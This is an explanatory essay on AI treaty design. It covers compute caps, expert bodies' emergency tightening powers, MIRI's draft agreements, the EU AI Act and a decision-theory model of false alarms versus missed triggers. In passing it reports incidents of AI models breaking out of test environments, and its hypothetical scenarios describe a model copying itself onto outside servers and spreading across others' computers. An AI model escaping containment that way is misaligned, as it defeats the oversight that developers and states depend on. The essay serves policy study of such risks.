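# False alarms and missed triggers when an expert body updates an AI treaty

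## The two mistakes a treaty's expert body can make

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would oblige states to limit what developers on their territory build or release. It could include a compute threshold, a cap on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. Negotiators set the cap when they write the treaty, but researchers keep improving the technology afterward. A treaty can allow for this by creating an expert body, a scientific or technical organ whose members judge whether the limits still fit. It can also include a trigger, so that a finding by the body starts a change in what the parties must do.

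An expert body with a trigger can make two mistakes. A false alarm occurs when its members bring about a tightening, meaning a change that makes the treaty's obligations stricter, in response to a danger that was not there. A missed trigger occurs when they fail to bring about a tightening before a dangerous capability exists. As far as public records show, no AI treaty with such a trigger is in force, so nobody has yet observed either mistake under one.

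### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Governments would cap training compute because they can count chips and operations, but their concern is what the finished model can do. The link between compute and capability shifts from year to year. Researchers find training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Developers also improve models after training by connecting them to tools or letting them use more computation on each answer, and a cap on training compute doesn't limit these improvements.

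Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP and that researchers halve the operations needed for a given level of performance every year. Three years after the signing, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To limit capability to the level the negotiators intended, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they do nothing, developers can comply with the treaty while building systems that the negotiators wanted to prevent.

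The real rate of drift is uncertain, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate from members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They estimate that the capacity for software tasks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, an expert body that reviews the limits once a year would face systems 3.3 to 8 times as capable on this one measure as those at its previous review. With a review every two years, they would be 11 to 64 times as capable. These figures probably overstate what would happen under a treaty, since part of the growth comes from larger training runs, which a cap would stop. Even so, a capability jump, meaning a rise faster than the review cycle allows for, could easily fall between two meetings.

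Limits can also become stricter than they need to be, for example if defenders learn to block the attacks a limit was meant to prevent. An expert body that can only tighten limits cannot correct this.

A treaty can make the body's finding binding or advisory. If the finding is binding, the stricter limit applies under the treaty's terms, without a new agreement among the parties. If it is advisory, the old limit stays until the parties agree to change it, and the finding obliges them at most to meet.

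### Four outcomes

Here, "danger" means that, under the old limit, some developer would have built a system with a dangerous capability before the next review. There are four possible cases, depending on whether there was danger and whether the body tightened the limit.

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit tightened** | Justified tightening: the dangerous system does not appear, and developers and users pay for the stricter limit | False alarm: developers and users pay for the stricter limit and nobody gains any safety |
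| **Limit not tightened** | Missed trigger: a developer builds the dangerous system within the rules | Justified restraint: work goes on and no harm follows |

Suppose that, under the treaty with the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, scores on a test of hacking skill triple within a few months. The expert body's members conclude that the next models trained at the cap will be able to shut down power grids, so they halve the cap to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Several companies cancel training runs, including one for a model meant to speed up drug discovery. A year later, a developer in a state outside the treaty trains a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, and it cannot shut down power grids. The expert body had raised a false alarm because the test's answers had leaked into the earlier models' training data and inflated their scores.

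Suppose instead that the members see the same scores, suspect a leak, and leave the cap alone until the next annual review, but the gain in skill is real. Seven months later a company finishes a legal run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the resulting model copies itself onto outside servers and keeps working there. A cap of 5 × 10²⁵ would have prohibited that run. The members have missed a trigger, on evidence that looked the same as in the false alarm.

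The drug-discovery company in the first story learned that the alarm was false only because one state had stayed outside the treaty. If every state had joined, nobody would have trained the larger model, and the false alarm would have looked the same as a justified tightening, with a stricter limit followed by no disaster. This is the prevention paradox, in which successful early action removes the evidence that it was needed. It protects a careless body as well as a careful one, because neither critics nor defenders can prove whether a tightening helped.

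A false alarm can still be a good decision. Members who see a one-in-ten chance of an uncontrollable system may be right to tighten the rules. If they do so every time they see exactly that chance, and their estimates are sound, about nine in ten of those decisions will be false alarms. The action threshold is the chance above which tightening has lower expected harm than not tightening, and it depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

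### Who bears the costs

A false alarm harms developers first. They cancel runs, leave chips idle, and can estimate the loss within days. Users also lose benefits, such as a medicine that a cancelled model would have helped to find, but they seldom know it because those benefits never existed.

States may lose standing, or believe that they do. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A cap on very large training runs would therefore affect few countries at first. It would reach other countries later, as their developers caught up, and their governments could reasonably suspect that the leaders had set the cap to hold them back. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), India has argued for some time that governance must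 not freeze the capability gap.

The same suspicion is strong in Beijing, and American export controls add to it. China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned on 4 December 2026 against a "technological iron curtain", and the latest American curbs on chips have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Export controls are one state's measure against another rather than a joint limit, but a government that has been subject to them will judge a stricter compute threshold with them in mind.

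Chinese experts at a Hong Kong forum around the start of December gave a good idea of how a false alarm would look from China. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news item, reports their reply to the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, who had called on 30 November for more caution in AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He proposed something like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Neither man denied that AI carries risks, but both opposed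 a general slowdown. A lower compute threshold would be such a slowdown, because it would stop harmless large models along with dangerous ones.

Washington worries that joint limits would make it lose its lead in AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI).

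The harm from a missed trigger falls on everyone the uncontrolled system can reach. That includes people in states that never joined the treaty and people who have never used AI.

The worst missed trigger would do far more harm than the worst false alarm. A system that nobody can control could do damage with no obvious limit, whereas a needless cap does harm mainly by delaying benefits. Those benefits may be large, though. A cap that holds back a treatment for five years leads to deaths the treatment would have prevented, and a government that leaves the treaty in anger after a false alarm loses its protection against the next real danger. Most missed triggers would also fall well short of the worst case. A model that helps criminals break into a hospital's network, for example, would do grave but limited harm. People who disagree about how cautious an expert body should be mostly disagree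 about how likely the worst case is.

Missed triggers can do more harm than false alarms, but the harm from false alarms is easier to see. Developers can document their losses at once, and they have the money and the motive to publicise them. The people a missed trigger would hurt cannot be identified until the harm occurs. An expert body will therefore probably hear far more about its false alarms than about the risks it missed until the first serious accident, after which it will face more pressure to avoid missed triggers.

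The harm from a false alarm is also easier to undo than the harm from a missed trigger. The parties can vote to raise a cap again, or let it lapse under a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless they renew it. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are already on thousands of computers. Still, lifting a limit does not reverse everything it changed. Anews reports that Alibaba, under American chip restrictions, is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips. Companies that have built a separate supply may not return to the old one, and inspectors might find chips from many separate suppliers harder to count. A false alarm may also weaken the response to the next warning, known as a cry-wolf effect, and repealing the limit does not fix that.

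### Where things stand in December 2026

None of the international institutions and proposals closest to an expert body with a trigger can change what a state must do, so for now a false alarm in the sense used here is hardly possible. If a dangerous capability is on its way, the mistake the international system can make is a missed trigger.

The closest existing equivalent to such an expert body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 UN member states had a seat. The members argued that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which describes how a trigger gets missed.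 Yet the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. This keeps the panel out of disputes over false alarms and leaves governments to decide when a finding calls for action. Tanner and colleagues note that the panel has a three-year remit, while the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

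China supports the UN's role. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Guo as wanting the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement this summer. If both institutions set up expert bodies, states could choose whichever body's findings suited them.

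In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union asked for something closer to a trigger when they signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the margins of the UN General Assembly, according to The Tribune. They want the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The power to convene is an advisory trigger, since states would have to meet but would not have to tighten anything. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign.

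About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, followed with an open letter on 13 October, after several incidents in which AI models had broken out of test environments. They proposed an international body to oversee containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. They also wrote that developers should at first isolate such models from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents reflect engineering failures more than any threat to human existence. Scientists of equal standing can thus place the same events in different columns of the table.

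Separately, US and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and set up a bilateral AI dialogue under the trade talks, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), the two sides also held the dialogue's first round during those meetings, agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, and promised to meet again before the end of November.

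The two governments could use the channel to warn each other, but they have not yet agreed on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, pointing out that both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

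On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

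UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's formal second round. By early December, no public account of that round had appeared, nor any confirmation that it took place.

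## What draft agreements and current law provide

No AI treaty of this kind is in force, so most of the clauses that would govern a false alarm or a missed trigger exist only in researchers' drafts. Two detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its staff wrote both to prevent human extinction, which they believe would probably result if companies used present methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task.

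Both drafts rely on compute thresholds. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under supervision, and not restrict smaller runs. The ban would start well below current practice, since developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The two drafts differ mainly in who governs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "fifteen-seat draft"), which appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten members would be elected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; the "US–China draft") would give the council two members at first,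 the United States and China.

### The thirty-day rule

In both drafts, a Director-General leads the technical staff who make up the expert body. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately, without asking anyone. The same power covers the number of chips an owner may keep outside monitored facilities (16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent) and the boundaries of banned research. Such a change is a provisional tightening, which lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

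Neither draft defines a security risk or requires the Director-General to publish evidence, so the power is broad. The thirty-day limit is therefore the main safeguard against harm from a false alarm. By reducing that harm, it also lowers the threshold for acting.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given AI capability fall threefold each year. That is about 9% in thirty days, so ordinary progress weakens a limit only slightly while a council takes a month to decide. But they also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A comparable invention would make a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as permissive as a limit of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP had been, possibly with little warning. The emergency power is mainly useful against sudden jumps like this.

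### Who can confirm, block or repeat a tightening

In both drafts, if the parties reach no decision on an emergency tightening, the old limit comes back by default. In the fifteen-seat draft, council members seek consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough, and no state has a veto. In the US–China draft, both governments must agree to keep a tightening, so either can end it after thirty days by withholding approval.

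A tightening under the US–China draft may not last that long. Each government has a veto over the technical staff's decisions, and the clause makes no exception for emergencies. One government could argue that it may cancel an emergency change on the first day, and the other could reply that such changes remain in effect for thirty days and the veto applies only after that. The commentary does not settle this.

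A change that the staff make without declaring an emergency may be more likely to last than an emergency change. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the US–China draft, the staff may update most definitions subject to the council's veto, which suggests that an ordinary change stands unless a government objects. An emergency change ends unless both governments approve it. If one government fails to respond, an ordinary change could therefore stand while an emergency change would end. This is uncertain, because the draft's article on the staff's powers lets them only propose ordinary changes.

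Neither draft has a separate reversal clause setting out who may undo a tightening, by what vote and on what evidence. Once the council has confirmed a stricter limit, the ordinary rules for changing thresholds apply. Under the fifteen-seat draft, the staff must propose a higher limit and a majority of the council must accept it. Under the US–China draft, either government can refuse. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. But if both governments believed a false alarm on day thirty and only one later changed its mind, the stricter limit would stay. Scher and colleagues concede that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions for little or no benefit, and give this as a reason for careful review.

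The articles on emergency changes and revision contain no rule against reissuing a lapsed change. A Director-General could lower the limit on day 0, let the change lapse on day 30, and lower the limit again on day 31. In the fifteen-seat draft, the council can dismiss the Director-General only with a two-thirds majority. If nine members oppose the tightening, they can reject it every month and still be one vote short of removing the person who reissues it. In the US–China draft, dismissal appears to need both governments, so one could protect a Director-General whose emergency changes it favored, and the other would have to rely on its veto. Negotiators could close this gap with a clause that allows a second emergency change only on new evidence.

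### Pauses, approvals and silence

The thirty-day limit applies only to changes in the general rules. In both drafts the staff can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. A pause needs no vote and lasts until the staff consider it safe to continue, although under the US–China draft either government could presumably veto it. Pausing all runs above 10²³ FLOP would have nearly the same effect as lowering the ban's threshold to 10²³, and the pause would not lapse.

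Developers also need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, but the two drafts differ on what happens without a decision. Under the fifteen-seat draft, the run may go ahead if the agency has not answered within 30 days of a report. The staff can extend this period as often as they like by giving notice, though states can appeal against excessive delays. A run would therefore go ahead by default only if the staff were too busy or careless to send a notice, but an overloaded agency could miss a trigger in this way. Under the US–China draft, the run cannot go ahead unless American and Chinese inspectors are both at the site and both approve it in writing.

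A false alarm could delay a training run or, much worse, lead to an attack. Under both drafts, parties must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Another article permits states to respond to such attempts with sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities. If the limits were tightened by mistake and a government then let a company start a harmless but unauthorised run, another state could treat the run as grounds for an attack. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the council would review it only afterwards.

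### One alarm under both drafts

Suppose the staff test a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and it performs as well as they would expect from one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁴. They suspect a new training method that saves as much compute as the transformer did. On day 0 the Director-General lowers the ban from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cancel out a 7.2-fold gain. That morning an American company had reported a planned run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 20 days on 350 H100 chips. The run is now over the limit, so the company has to wait. The staff prepare a new test with questions that no model has seen, and the results will take 42 days.

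In the false alarm, the old test's answers had leaked, as in the earlier example, and the company's model would be harmless. In the real danger, the new method works, and the model could spread across other people's computers. Nobody can tell the two cases apart before day 42. We assume that nine of the fifteen council members want to keep the lower limit, and that in the two-member council China wants to keep it and the United States does not.

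| Day | Fifteen-seat draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General lowers the limit, and the company cannot start. | The same, unless the US can veto the change at once. |
| 29 | Council members begin 24 hours of talks and reach no consensus. | The two governments disagree. |
| 30 | Nine members vote to keep the lower limit, which now has no end date. | The US withholds approval and the limit returns to 10²⁴. The Chinese inspector still refuses to approve the run. |
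| 42, if false alarm | The new test reveals the leak, and the staff propose restoring the old limit. | The new test reveals the leak. The Chinese inspector can approve the run, but has no deadline for doing so. |
| 43, if false alarm | A majority restores the old limit, and the company can go ahead once it has approval. | The company may still be waiting. |
| 42, if real danger | The test confirms the danger, and the lower limit stays. | The test confirms the danger. The Director-General lowers the limit again, and the US may now agree to keep it. |

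The results are more similar than the voting rules suggest. In the US–China draft, one government cannot keep the general limit low, but its inspector can stop any single run from starting, so Washington's refusal on day 30 does not help its company. The inspector's power protects people when the danger is real, but it also lets one government prolong a false alarm for as long as it wants. The cost to this company would be modest, with chips worth about $11 million at 2025 prices standing idle for six weeks or more. The total cost to all developers who had planned runs above the new limit would be larger.

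The fifteen-seat draft gives the least protection if members reject the lower limit. Suppose eight members vote against it on day 30 and the staff have failed to answer the company's report. The run becomes lawful that day and ends on day 50. The staff could still pause it when the new test confirms the danger on day 42, but they would be too late if the test took 51 days.

### Why MIRI's staff would not wait

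Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a danger to appear before pausing AI development, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities and a later pause could easily come too late. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Delay would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres.

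The point about prediction is strong, but it also counts against the trigger, because if nobody can predict capabilities, the Director-General cannot either, and many emergency tightenings would be false alarms. MIRI's staff rely less on the trigger because they set the first limit so low that most of the training runs they fear would already be illegal. Developers and users would then lose the next generation of general-purpose models whether or not those models were dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who put the chance at one in a million might consider the starting limit a false alarm too.

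### A pause for one model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which contains no general ban. A developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of its models, security and management. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries, would examine the models during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development paused.

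The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. Crossing it would trigger audits rather than a ban, so setting it too low would do less harm than in MIRI's drafts. A mistaken pause would also affect only one model and its developer.

Scholefield and colleagues set no time limit on a pause and no procedure for lifting one. They also leave unclear what happens when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They want developers to convince the institutes that it does not, but they require a pause only when the institutes determine that it does. If the institutes are unsure, a developer could argue that it may continue, while a worried government could argue that it must pause. The institutes would probably be unsure in many of the hardest cases.

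The proposal also does not provide for a vote when institutes disagree. It notes that an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country, and that the others would probably have to accept its results. If the American institute cleared an American model, Chinese officials would have to accept or reject its finding without having seen the same evidence. China had no official institute when the proposal appeared, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

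Much would depend on what the examiners counted as proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Luca Righetti, a researcher, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes may not be dangerous, since it may answer biology questions without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade sceptical officials, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make one with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty, would make developers provide positive evidence that a system is safe. Righetti's approach would produce fewer false alarms, but an institute could miss a trigger while it ran the trial. Miotti and Wasil's approach would catch more dangers but also stop more harmless models, because, as they acknowledge, developers cannot yet explain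 how their systems reach conclusions.

The proposals in the review also differ widely on where supervision should start. The lowest threshold is 10²¹ FLOP and the highest first threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising it as often as every couple of months.

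### How a limit would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax a limit. The paper assumes a cap on training compute between the NATO members and China, with a few weaker states outside. A relaxation condition is one that, once met, leads to a higher cap. Finke judges each candidate by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: whether the condition shows that the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper.
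2. Sovereignty: whether states keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether a similar condition has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
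| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they conflict in one place. For a treaty with no relaxation condition, the researcher rates precedent as low in the text but medium in the table.

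Progress in preparedness means better safety research and societies that are readier for economic or political shocks. It gets the only high rating for accuracy, but nobody has defined how much progress would be enough. Finke gives an example of a misleading measure. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for raising the cap, the parties would have raised it on a false assurance.

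A fixed time limit is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties. Finke objects that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing to expand, leading to a rush of training after the end date. Lobbyists also know from the date when to press governments. Preparation is less of a concern under MIRI's thirty-day rule, since a company can do little to prepare in a month beyond keeping its chips and data ready. The lobbying problem remains, and a company would need to persuade only one government in the two-member council.

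Finke recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The agreement appears to end by default, which strengthens the states that want no cap, because they need only refuse both the conditions and the extension. The recommendation also contains no trigger for lowering the cap. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the cap would allow the equivalent of 243 times the original compute after five years.

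A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. Members would need time to respond if a state outside the treaty started building one. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. MIRI's drafts require twelve months' notice, and a state that leaves must also surrender or disable its large chip clusters. MIRI's staff want to make leaving hard because other states might follow and race to build superintelligence. Finke worries that states with no acceptable way out would break the treaty instead.

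Finke also surveyed exit clauses in older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None provides for the treaty to end once it has achieved its purpose. Most deal with states that want to leave early. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. MIRI's drafts use almost the same words, and a government could cite a damaging false alarm as such an event.

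Other parties may not accept a state's reason for withdrawing. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some governments, including the United States, still do not recognise it. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only if all parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. There are rare exceptions, such as a fundamental change of circumstances.

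### The EU AI Act

The existing law closest to these drafts is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It is a regulation rather than a treaty, and it binds companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the rules below are from the original text.

The Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell them. A false alarm therefore takes up a developer's time and money but seldom blocks a model. Scholefield and colleagues list the 10²⁵ threshold as a precedent for a treaty, along with the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in an executive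 order by President Biden and in a California bill that the governor vetoed.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Under MIRI's thirty-day rule, by contrast, a change is cancelled unless it is confirmed. The EU procedure is much slower, because a stricter threshold can't take effect for three months unless both institutions clear it sooner. At the threefold yearly rate, developers would need about a quarter less compute for the same capability by then.

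A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model as one with systemic risk, even if its developer used fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. This guards against a missed trigger when a small model turns out to be unusually capable. The Commission can also investigate, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The alert is advisory, so the Commission may decide to do nothing, whereas the Director-General in MIRI's draft agreement acts first and seeks approval afterwards.

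A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. With the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties continue to apply.

If the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A better test that showed the original alarm to be false would probably count. A developer who believes the Commission misread the evidence it already had would find this route harder to use and might have to go to court. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

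## Theory: when tightening is worth its cost

MIRI's drafts let a Director-General tighten the rules over a security risk, but nobody has specified how likely that risk has to be. Decision theory offers a way to set this threshold using four quantities, and most disagreements about when to tighten stem from disagreement over one of them.

### The action threshold

The probability of danger is p, and the loss if the dangerous system appears is L. Tightening has a cost, C, which developers and users bear whether or not there was any danger. A stricter limit seldom prevents the whole loss, so the calculation also includes e, the share of L that the limit averts.

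If the expert body's members leave the limit alone, the expected loss is p × L. If they tighten it, society pays C for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the tightening doesn't avert, which comes to C + p × (1 − e) × L. Tightening has the lower expected cost when

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold.

In an invented case where C is 1, L is 100 and e is 0.5, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. If p is 5%, tightening averts an expected loss of 2.5 at a cost of 1. If p is 1%, it averts only 0.5, so it isn't worth the cost. Members who tighten 100 times at exactly 2% will do so unnecessarily about 98 times. They will still break even, because the two justified tightenings avert a loss of 50 each, which equals the total cost of 100.

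All four quantities are hard to estimate, and e is harder than it looks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast to develop AI, separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of continuing to use existing ones. A lower compute cap does nothing about the models people already use or about developers in states outside the treaty. If nobody learns to make AI safer while the cap holds, it may only postpone the loss.

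C can also exceed the value of the cancelled training runs. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. If AI investors react the same way, they will hold back for fear that someone will use the treaty trigger, so the trigger causes losses even in years when nobody uses it.

### Why a good test gives mostly false alarms

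Members can't observe p. They see test results and have to infer p from them, and the inference often goes against intuition.

Suppose there is real danger in 1 review out of 20. The tests raise an alarm in 90% of the reviews with danger and, by mistake, in 10% of those without. In 1,000 reviews, 50 involve danger, and the tests catch 45 of these. The other 950 reviews produce 95 false alarms. Of the 140 alarms, 45 are real, or about a third. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

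(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

Safe reviews outnumber dangerous ones by nineteen to one, so the tests produce more false alarms than correct ones despite a modest error rate on safe reviews and a high success rate on dangerous ones.

In the invented case above, members should still act on every alarm, since the 32% chance of danger after an alarm is sixteen times the action threshold. When the tests raise no alarm, the chance of danger falls to 5 in 860, or 0.6%, and members should leave the limit alone. So the tests are useful even though about two alarms in three are false.

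Whether members should tighten the treaty after an alarm depends on how common danger is. If danger is present in 1 review out of 200, an alarm means a 4% chance of danger, which justifies tightening even though about 96% of alarms are false. If danger is present in only 1 review out of 1,000, an alarm from the same tests means a 0.9% chance, and members should ignore the alarm. There is no record of past AI treaties from which to estimate this rate.

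One possible remedy for false alarms is to require a second positive test before tightening. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 81% of double alarms are real. The table compares four policies over the same 1,000 reviews, using the invented costs.

| Policy | False alarms | Missed triggers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tighten | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
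| Always tighten | 950 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Tighten after one positive test | 95 | 5 | 2,890 |
| Tighten after two positive tests | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3,025 |

The second test removes nine out of ten false alarms but leaves everyone slightly worse off. It saves 90 units in unnecessary or forgone tightenings, but it lets through 4.5 more dangers, each of which adds a loss of 50. The independence assumption also favors the second test, because if leaked answers inflated the first score, they would also inflate the score on a second test drawn from the same bank of questions.

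### Lost trust and provisional measures

The cry-wolf effect lowers e. If e drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the action threshold rises from 2% to 5%. A 3% risk would then no longer justify tightening the limit, because too few developers would comply.

Members could count this loss in advance. Suppose that one false alarm lowers e from 0.50 to 0.45, and that there is a 20% chance of a real danger later in the treaty's life. The expected loss from weaker compliance is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100, or 1, which equals the burden of the tightening itself. Including this loss raises the action threshold from 2% to 3.9%. The loss of trust can also reverse the comparison in the table, making the two-test policy better if each false alarm causes a trust loss of more than about 1.6 units. These figures are invented, and experiments and field studies are needed to measure how much trust people really lose.

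A provisional tightening lowers C instead. Suppose the stricter limit costs 0.1 in its first month and 0.9 over the rest of the year, and that a month is long enough to learn for certain whether there is danger. Members then bear the remaining 0.9 only if the danger is real. Tightening is worthwhile when p × (50 − 0.9) > 0.1, so the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

That result depends on the evidence arriving before the members vote. If the new test took six weeks, the evidence would arrive too late under MIRI's thirty-day rule.

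The 0.2% threshold also doesn't account for lost trust. Members who act at 0.2% will raise hundreds of false alarms for each real one. If every lapsed tightening loses 1 unit of trust, as in the example above, the threshold for a provisional measure rises back to 2.2%. Provisional measures keep their advantage only if governments and the public see them as precautions and don't blame the members when no danger is found.

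### How long the evidence takes

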